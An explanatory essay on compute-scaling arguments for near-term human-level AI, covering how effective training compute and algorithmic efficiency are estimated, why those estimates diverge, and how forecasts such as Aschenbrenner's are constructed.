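# Scaling-based arguments for short AI timelines and the case against extrapolating effective training compute

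## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Proponents of scaling-based arguments for short AI timelines expect artificial intelligence to match skilled people at most mental work within a few years. They reason that the computation behind AI systems is growing very fast and that ability has so far grown with it. Their arguments centre on effective training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, multiplied by a factor for how much more each operation now achieves thanks to better algorithms and data. They estimate that it grows about tenfold a year. Critics doubt anyone can measure it well or that it can keep growing at that pace, and they see no firm link between it and work people would pay for.

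A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level, usually given as a median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the odds are even. The forecast date depends heavily on the level chosen. Broadly, a human-level system can do nearly all the cognitive work a skilled person can do, but forecasters often mean something narrower or wider. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted by language models and checked by researchers, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. It reports that central estimates from prediction markets and models built on compute trends fall in the 2030s. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier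 than in a survey the year before. The same researchers' median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to use, was 2116.

### How a language model is made and run

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers set them in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model takes in a stretch of text from a huge collection and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the text and shifts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model predicts text very well. Pretraining loss is the model's average error on text held out from training, and perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*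 (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that the many other techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from this one simple process.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts problems, a checking program or a rater scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. A forecaster who tracks only that loss therefore misses whatever reinforcement learning adds.

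Inference is the use of a trained model. The model produces one token at a time, adding each one to the input for the next, and every token requires computation. A model that writes out long reasoning before it answers uses more inference compute on a question than one that answers immediately.

### Counting the computation

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. In *AI and compute* (2018), a survey of large training runs, OpenAI estimated this total by counting the multiply-and-add steps needed to process one training example, with each step counted as two operations. It multiplied the result by three, because working out the adjustments to the parameters takes about twice as much computation as making the prediction, and then by the number of examples and the number of passes through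 them. For AlexNet, an influential image classifier of 2012, this comes to 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million images × 90 passes, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. OpenAI also made an estimate from the hardware, assuming that two graphics chips ran for five and a half days at a third of their top speed, and got nearly the same answer. It aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three across the survey.

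For a standard language model the rule reduces to about six operations per parameter per token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any training run it knew of in mid-2026.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2. Grok 4 used nine orders of magnitude more training compute than AlexNet. Forecasters like this unit because growth by a constant yearly factor adds the same number of orders of magnitude each year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

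That figure leaves out algorithmic improvements. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) include them in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, where they estimate the yearly growth of effective compute by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The last is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen each year. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten, or one order of magnitude a year. They add that the uncertainty in each factor compounds, so the true rate could be significantly higher or lower.

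### The four premises

The argument for short timelines needs four premises.

1. Effective training compute will grow by several more orders of magnitude within a few years.
2. AI ability rises predictably with effective training compute.
3. That much growth is enough to reach human-level systems.
4. Ability measured in this way carries over to economically useful cognitive work, meaning mental work that someone would pay for, judged by its result in real use.

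The argument needs all four premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41% chance. A false premise would remove this reason for thinking human-level AI is near, but it would not show that human-level AI is far off.

Genewein and colleagues divide the question into how much compute there will be and what AI will be able to do with it. They consider the amount easier to forecast because compute has grown steadily for a decade or more. They think it is plausible that effective compute will grow another thousandfold by the end of the decade, but they also think AI under present methods may equally reach its limits by then.

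Sceptics of premise 1 argue that the inputs will run short. Epoch AI, for instance, expects the leading developers' compute to grow more slowly once they hold a large share of the world's chips and have to wait for factories to make more. Lewis (2026) objects to premise 2 in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI ability has equal units, so nobody can say whether one gain is larger than another. The objection to premise 3 is that nobody knows how much compute a human-level system takes. The objection to premise 4 is that rising test scores are not a trend in paid work and give no basis for extending one. A further objection, that the algorithmic multiplier has no single value, applies to both premises 1 and 2, since they rely on effective compute being one well-defined quantity.

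### Extrapolating in compute and in calendar time

Premise 2 relates ability to compute, and dates enter only through premise 1. Many forecasters take a shortcut by plotting past scores against time and extending the line. The two methods agree while compute grows at a constant rate, so they are easy to confuse.

Suppose that every order of magnitude of effective compute adds 10 points to a test score, that compute has been growing by one order of magnitude a year, and that human level is 40 points above today's best model. Extrapolating this trend puts human-level performance four years away. Now suppose growth slows to half an order of magnitude a year after the second year.

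| Years from now | Points gained if growth stays steady | Points gained if growth halves after year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 |
| 6 | 60 | 40 |

The relation between compute and score is the same in both columns, but human level arrives two years later in the second. If growth fell to a quarter of an order of magnitude a year, reaching human level would take ten years. A forecaster who tracked scores only by date could not predict either delay from the first two years of scores.

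A slowdown of this kind is a real possibility, partly because developers may soon stop lengthening their training runs, which have grown in duration by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense and that the leading developers will reach that limit around 2027, though they could respond by using more chips at once.

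Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out the consequences for time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. They begin with two equations:

*Y = F(AC)*

*dA/dt ∝ A*¹⁻ᵝ *E*ᵏ, with β and k above zero

Here *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is physical training compute, *A* is the algorithmic multiplier and *E* is the compute that researchers spend on experiments. (The exponent *k* is λ in the original.) In the second equation, better algorithms come out of experiments, and the power of *A* allows for ideas becoming harder to find. When *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at *k*/β times the growth rate of *E*. Suppose also that training and experiments keep fixed shares of total research compute. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady exponential rates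 from 2019 to 2025, and it follows that

growth rate of *Y* = *c* × growth rate of (*E* + *C*)

with *c* constant. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon. Better algorithms do not fill the gap, because in this model they too depend on compute.

Whitfill and colleagues then use OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, they project that models will reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

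Those dates rest on two contestable assumptions. The first is that compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress, which rules out a feedback loop in which AI researchers improve AI without more chips. The second is that *c* keeps its value after 2025. To test whether the underlying relation is stable, the three looked at the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers each used one recipe for several model sizes. With compute and time horizon on logarithmic scales, a single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after correcting for the ratio of training data to parameters, which differed between model sizes. The fit flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the three do not treat the result as decisive.

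Progress can also suddenly outpace a calendar trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fitted lines to the losses OpenAI had published for its models since GPT-3.5. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Extending the earlier line by date would have given a badly wrong forecast, but a plot against release dates cannot show whether a line drawn against compute would have held. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, raises the same difficulty about Anthropic's Mythos, a model with striking hacking skills that came out two months after its predecessor. The jump might be due to an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic cannot sustain. If so, Mythos was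 ahead of the calendar trend but roughly on the compute trend.

### From "AI and Compute" to the short-timeline essays

The modern form of the argument dates from 2018, when OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is roughly tenfold a year and 300,000-fold in all. Moore's law, usually stated as a doubling every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase. Most of the growth came from researchers paying for more chips and using them in parallel. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) replied that the money would soon run out. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, cost about $10 million and that costs were rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, he calculated, a single experiment would cost $200 billion, or 1% of American output, within five or six years, and even with much cheaper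 hardware the trend could last ten years at most. Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* was more pessimistic. It argued that if researchers had been using far more compute than anyone realised, then each unit of compute had produced less progress than people thought, and the progress was less sustainable. A reply from March 2019, *On AI and Compute*, used the equation capability = compute × algorithms to argue that the finding could mean either that algorithms were worse than people believed or that AI systems were more capable. It added that compute might in any case pass the level of the human brain before its growth stopped.

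Carey was right that training compute could not keep growing tenfold every year. By his figures, AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2017. Tenfold annual growth from there would have led to nearly 10³¹ FLOP by the middle of 2025. Grok 4, released then, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than four orders of magnitude less. Compute has kept growing, though, and Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020 for leading language models. Grok 4's total is also close to Carey's median estimate for simulating a human brain through eighteen years of life. He had expected that much compute to be enough for adult human intelligence only if the learning algorithm was as efficient as the brain's.

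In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, gave premise 2 a quantitative basis by publishing scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating a language model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. Ajeya Cotra addressed premise 3 in her "biological anchors" report of the same year, where she estimated the compute requirement from brains and evolution and asked when someone could afford it. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner relied less on biology. He counted the orders of magnitude of effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and projected a comparable step by 2027, which he thought could plausibly bring AGI. In *AI 2027* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up. By 2026 Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind were using Aschenbrenner's single growth rate for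 effective compute in their projections, though they remarked that forecasts of this kind "sound like science-fiction".

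## How effective training compute is defined and measured

Effective training compute is the product of two quantities:

*E = C × A*

*C* is physical training compute in FLOP, and *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which equals 1 in a chosen base year. *E* stood for experiment compute in the equations of Whitfill and colleagues, but from here on it stands for effective compute. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and base-year methods would have needed ten times as much for the same performance, then *A* is 10 and *E* is 10²⁶ FLOP.

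Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the growth of the two, measured in orders of magnitude, can be added. The training compute of notable AI models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, or 0.61 orders of magnitude. If efficiency triples each year, it adds another 0.48, and effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, or 1.1 orders of magnitude.

Outsiders can estimate *C*, but nobody can observe *A* directly, because it compares a real training run with a hypothetical one, the much larger run that a team using old methods would have needed to match the new model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) likens the usual method to how economists measure productivity. Economists estimate how much of a rise in output comes from extra labour and capital and call the remainder productivity growth. AI researchers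 likewise attribute to algorithms whatever improvement extra compute doesn't explain, so any error elsewhere in the calculation ends up in their estimate of algorithmic progress.

Gains in chip utilization can be mistakenly counted in both *C* and *A*. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes imagines a company whose chips run at 60% of their top speed. When the company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the rate drops to 40% until engineers bring it back up to 60%. Someone could call that a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but the number of operations performed already reflects the recovered speed, so multiplying it into *A* would count it twice. Byrnes, who has never trained a large model, suspects that developers' own figures include this kind of double-counting. He gives the example of a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei,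 Anthropic's chief executive.

### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate of *A*. They gathered more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 that measured how well language models predicted two standard collections of text. They then started from a scaling law:

*L = L₀ + a/Nᵅ + b/Dᵝ*

*L* is the model's loss, *N* is its number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. *L₀* is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data became, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other letters are constants, and the two fractions shrink as the model and the data grow.

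The next step was to let the passage of time act like extra parameters and extra data. For a model from year *t*, they replaced *N* and *D* with

effective *N* = *N* × exp[*n*(*t* − *t₀*)]

effective *D* = *D* × exp[*d*(*t* − *t₀*)]

where *t₀* is the base year and *n* and *d* are rates that the fit has to find. Training compute is roughly six times *N* times *D*, so multiplying the two lines gives

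*A* = exp[(*n* + *d*)(*t* − *t₀*)]

Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, so *n* + *d* is about 1.04 and *A* grows 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, a loss that required 8 × 10²² FLOP in the base year would require 10²² FLOP two years later. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to *A* growing between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year. Even so, they concluded that growth in physical compute contributed more to progress over the period than better algorithms did.

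Anson Ho, the first author, later reviewed the weaknesses of such estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). With updated data, the interval for the 2024 result widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. The fit also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, but those with the most compute may also have the best methods, in which case the fit cannot properly separate the two. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than the published one.

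The choice of performance level matters too, as *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out. Work on image recognition gives an idea of how much. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* fitted a statistical model to a hundred vision systems on the same test, ImageNet, and estimated a halving every nine months. At a high enough performance level, *A* may have no finite value, because an old method that stops improving below that level could not reach it with any amount of compute.

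### Why later estimates are higher

Most newer estimates hold a benchmark score fixed instead of a loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues did so in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI fits to many benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score equals *k* times the logarithm of its compute, plus a term for the quality of its methods. They estimated *k* from families of models that shared the same methods, then measured how fast the quality term rose. They found that the compute needed to reach a given score fell about sixfold a year. But *k* came from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series, and the estimate ranged from twofold to fiftyfold depending on which family was used to calculate *k*. Whitfill and colleagues used their own statistical model and estimated about threefold a year.

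A more direct approach is to pick a score, find the model that had reached it with the least training compute by each date, and fit a trend line to those compute figures. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, did this for models from 2023 to 2025, fitting a separate line for each score level on an index that averages ten benchmarks. The compute required fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average weighted by his own judgement of each line's reliability. As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and outperformed it.

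Trend lines fitted to so few points can be badly wrong. Scher's individual slopes ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, over a year.

| Estimate | What is held fixed | Gain in efficiency per year | Range given |
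|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | 2.8× | 1.8× to 5.3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | ECI score | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Anson Ho's best guess, in the Epoch AI essay | Ability after all stages of training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher | Score on a ten-benchmark index | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200×, around a best guess of 20× |

Part of the difference between estimates from benchmark scores and estimates from pretraining loss is real, because benchmark scores also reflect training after pretraining. Other parts come from the measurement. Newer models often write long reasoning before they answer, so they reach a given score with less training compute but more inference compute. Developers also train on material that resembles popular benchmarks, which can raise a model's scores without improving its other work equally.

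The estimates differ most in what they measure. Scher's measures catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. The argument for short timelines depends on progress at the frontier, which is how much the best possible model at a given level of compute improves. Catch-up is often easier because developers can learn from the existing model, for example through distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute. If the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed to copy its abilities, but it does not help a developer with another 10²⁵ FLOP surpass them. Scher draws the same distinction and presents his figure only as a rate of catch-up. Multiplying it by the growth of physical compute would therefore overstate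 how fast effective compute grows at the frontier.

The uncertainty is large even without the catch-up figures. Anson Ho's range for algorithmic progress is twofold to fiftyfold a year. Combined with 4.1-fold annual growth in physical compute, this means effective compute would grow by between 0.9 and 2.3 orders of magnitude a year. At those rates, a thousandfold increase would take between 16 months and just over three years.

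### Gains that grow with scale

So far *A* has depended only on the date, but Byrnes describes a case in which it also depends on the amount of compute. Suppose a new design is *N* times as efficient as the old one at the compute levels of 2018, and 10*N* times as efficient at those of 2025. Developers switch to it in 2018, then build larger and larger models without changing the algorithms again. Efficiency relative to the old design still rises tenfold in seven years, or about 39% a year.

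In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this had happened to language models. They replaced the single multiplier with a function of compute, *f(C)*. If the old method needs compute *C* to reach a given loss, the new one needs *C/f(C)*. An innovation is scale-dependent if *f* changes with *C*.

Researchers took a small modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, and replaced its components one at a time with older versions. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the improvements combined, including the switch from the older LSTM design, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped.

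They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. The loss above an assumed floor of 1.9 fell in proportion to *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁷ for LSTMs and *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁸⁹ for transformers with components from 2017. Updating those components changed the transformer exponent only slightly, from −0.089 to −0.093.

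The small difference between 0.067 and 0.089 compounds as compute grows. To match a transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM needs compute proportional to *C* raised to the power 0.089/0.067, or *C*¹·³³. The transformer's advantage grows as *C*⁰·³³, so it roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the advantage grows about 1.6-fold a year without any new ideas.

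Gundlach and colleagues found a second change that saved more compute at larger scales, in how developers divided compute between parameters and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most extra compute into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who built the Chinchilla model, found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Under the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, switching to the 2022 approach saves about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and 18-fold at 10²⁴.

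For a typical notable model of 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they put the pieces together like this:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352× |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7× |
| Everything else they counted, at any scale | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, where gains add instead of multiplying. The total is 2.1-fold a year since 2012, compared with Ho and colleagues' 2.8-fold. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would have produced in ten years. These figures are hard to reconcile with *From AGI to ASI*, which attributes the historical gains mainly to many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer.

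These totals depend on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude short of the level in the table. When Gundlach and colleagues widened or narrowed the gap between the LSTM and transformer slopes by a quarter, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They also assumed that developers followed the 2020 advice on balancing model size and training data until the 2022 correction, but for many models nobody knows whether they did. The finding that transformers scale better than LSTMs is much more secure than any particular share of the total.

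### Why a single multiplier misleads

When *f* depends on compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary transformers. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures improvement over the methods developers would otherwise use today.

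Cunningham and colleagues show the consequences with two simple formulas. In this section's symbols, with *Y* for ability, the usual assumption is

*Y* = *A* × *C*

At the opposite extreme, suppose that better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to exploit them:

*Y* = min(*A*, *C*) × *C*

where min(*A*, *C*) is the smaller of the two numbers. Let *A* be 1,000 throughout, in arbitrary units. If compute rises from 10 to 100, ability rises from 100 to 10,000. An analyst who assumes the first formula divides ability by compute and concludes that algorithms improved tenfold, from 10 to 100, when they did not improve at all. If compute then stays at 100, so does the measured *A*, and even a brilliant new algorithm that raised the true *A* to a million would leave ability unchanged.

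Cunningham and colleagues think the evidence on scaling is enough to reject the first formula, though nobody claims that the second describes real AI systems. They still use the first, with a warning, for a rough calculation of how ability responds to better algorithms, because there are no estimates at several scales to replace it.

They also offer a reply in defense of algorithmic progress. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because compute was growing, which made those algorithms more useful. If compute had been scarce, researchers would have had more reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs, as university labs already do to some extent. If so, a shortage of compute would redirect algorithmic progress, not simply end it. Past data can't show whether this is right, because compute has grown throughout the period.

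### Better data against better models

The term "algorithmic efficiency" also obscures how much of the gain comes from the training text. Anson Ho notes that if efficiency had grown tenfold a year, methods would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models' designs do not seem different enough to explain such a gain. He thinks scale-dependence explains part of the discrepancy and better data another large part, because developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully selected and often machine-written text.

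Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the contributions of model recipes and training data separately. They took a published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using combinations of recipes and collections from different years. The 2019 collection held about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on far more of the web and used a trained filter to keep the text most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because loss depends on the text a model learned from and would not have been a fair measure.

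With 10¹⁹ FLOP of training, six years of progress made training 12.0 times more efficient through better data and 3.7 times more efficient through better recipes. The two kinds of gain were largely independent, as adding the effect of the recipe to the effect of the data accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying the two gains gives a total of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

Grok 4 used more than ten million times as much compute as these models, and the balance could be quite different at that scale. Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for large models, because a large model has enough capacity to absorb almost any text, including poor text that would waste a small model's limited capacity. A developer that filters too strictly also runs short of text and has to repeat it, which hurts performance. Gundlach and colleagues cite a larger comparison, at 10²⁰ to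 10²² FLOP, in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another. That study also claimed a tenfold gain for the new collection it introduced.

The 3.7-fold figure probably understates the value of work on model design. Patel and Han argue that much of this work makes very large runs possible, for example by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. This benefit barely appears in a comparison of small runs. In *E = C × A*, it raises *C* by letting developers use compute that they otherwise could not have used.

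### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides cleaner evidence of algorithmic progress, though again at small scale. Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a language model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss on a fixed collection of text as quickly as possible. Every record comes with its code. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. Nearly all of the improvement came from needing fewer operations, while faster use of the hardware contributed only about 1.1-fold.

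Most of the contest's 31-fold gain in under two years came from catching up with existing work. Entrants started from a recipe close to that of GPT-2 and gained 6.7-fold by importing published techniques and software, a further 3.0-fold by adapting existing ideas, and 1.6-fold from ideas invented in the contest. It is fairer to spread the gain over the years since GPT-2 came out in 2019, which gives about 1.6-fold a year. That is close to the 1.5-fold a year at small scale that Cunningham and colleagues quote from Gundlach and colleagues. Better data would increase the total gain, perhaps by a factor of ten over the whole period, but details of GPT-2's training are too sparse for a good estimate.

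Some of the contest's tricks work only for small models, but others carry over to larger ones. For example, the developers of the much larger Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters that began in the speedrun. None of the innovations clearly became more valuable with scale, so the contest shows progress without the scale-dependent gains that dominate the extrapolation of Gundlach and colleagues.

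Estimates of progress based on reproducing GPT-2 also depend heavily on what one counts. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Byrnes instead compares costs. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2, and the nanochat project now matches its scores on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, roughly 600 times less. He guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for 6-fold of this, better learning algorithms for 5-fold, software tuned to the hardware for 2.5-fold and better data for 8-fold. Only the algorithms and data belong in *A* as defined here, and together they account for a 40-fold improvement, or 1.7-fold a year.

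### When the combined measure can still forecast

A defender of the extrapolation can accept all of this and reply that a forecaster does not need to know why effective compute grew. If ability has risen steadily while compute and algorithms improved together, and both keep improving at the same rates, ability should keep rising as before. An error in *A* then does little harm. A forecaster who thinks efficiency grew tenfold a year, when it grew threefold, will also underestimate how much ability rose with each order of magnitude of effective compute, and the two errors cancel when the forecaster extends the trend.

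The reply holds only while compute and efficiency grow at their old relative rates. The table uses the example from the start of this section, in which compute grows 4.1-fold a year and measured efficiency grows threefold. It shows the growth of effective compute, in orders of magnitude a year, under three assumptions about how much of the efficiency gain comes from scaling up earlier inventions.

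| Growth of physical compute | None from scaling | Half from scaling | All from scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues as before | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Halves | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Stops | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0 |

The first row is the same in all three columns, so a record of steady growth fits all three cases equally well. If compute stopped growing, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take about six years in the first column and more than twelve in the second, and would never happen in the third. The combined measure also fails for any forecast that changes one factor and holds the other fixed, such as a forecast of what automated AI researchers could achieve without more chips.

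How much this weakens the case for short timelines depends on how soon compute growth slows and which column is closest to the truth. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calls scale-dependence only "weak evidence" against inferring future algorithmic progress from the past. That seems fair for a forecast of two or three years with compute still growing fast, but too mild for one that runs past a slowdown. The third column is unlikely, since the speedrun entrants and Patel and Han both found gains at fixed compute. Anson Ho also says that AI systems improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms. But the rates measured at fixed compute, 1.6-fold to 1.9-fold a year, are well below the threefold or more that forecasters usually assume. They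 also come from models trained with less than a millionth of frontier compute.

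## How much more compute would be enough

If effective compute keeps growing and ability keeps rising with it, the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much more growth it takes. The arithmetic is simple:

years to go = orders of magnitude still needed ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

The amount of compute required is hard to estimate because nobody has built a human-level system. Forecasters have to infer it from something they can observe. Aschenbrenner reasons from the size of an earlier improvement, Cotra from the human brain, Epoch AI from the statistics of text, and the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*) from how much AI already helps programmers.

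### Repeating the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4

Aschenbrenner gives his count in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He defines AGI as a system that could do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He thinks such systems would be enough because they would soon solve whatever problems remained.

He begins with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in 2019, GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³ in 2020, and GPT-4 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ in 2023. He puts the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 3,000-fold to 10,000-fold, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. He adds one or two orders of magnitude for better algorithms. His trend rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year would give two over four years, but he allows for as little as one because GPT-3 was largely a bigger GPT-2 and OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022.

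He then projects both quantities to the end of 2027:

| Orders of magnitude gained | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |

If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, together they would add only four orders of magnitude in four years. Reaching Aschenbrenner's best guess of five would require something extra, such as a training cluster costing more than $100 billion. He called a cluster of that size plausible, and one costing tens of billions very likely.

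To translate orders of magnitude into ability, he puts GPT-2 roughly at the level of a preschooler, GPT-3 at that of an elementary school child and GPT-4 at that of a smart high-school student. He therefore expects another step of the same size to lead to models that match or outperform experts. He also expects gains from "unhobbling", which means removing handicaps that keep a model from using abilities it already has, for example by letting it write out its reasoning or operate a computer. He thinks unhobbling will turn chatbots into something like remote employees.

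The comparison to school ages is the weakest part of this argument. Aschenbrenner himself calls it "difficult and flawed" and grants that GPT-4's abilities were uneven. But the forecast requires a scale on which two steps can be the same size, and school ages don't provide one. The gap between ages four and seventeen is thirteen years, the same as between seventeen and thirty, but few people would call the gains in ability equal. Much of what people gain in the later period is training and experience in a particular job.

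One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten went further, arguing in 2026 that AI will never be "as smart as humans" in any clear sense, because it is already far better than people at some things and far worse at others. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, suggested that a better measure would be how long a task has to be before people outperform AI, since AI beats people at short tasks but loses to them at long ones.

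The extrapolation also relies on only two intervals, GPT-2 to GPT-3 and GPT-3 to GPT-4. Two intervals judged by eye cannot show whether ability is rising steadily with each order of magnitude or starting to level off. Aschenbrenner replies that the underlying trends are much longer, citing a consistent relation between compute and prediction error over 15 orders of magnitude and one between compute and coding scores over six. These trends are a good reason to expect further improvement, but neither shows where a model would reach the level of an AI researcher, so the estimate of how much more compute that would take still rests on the analogy.

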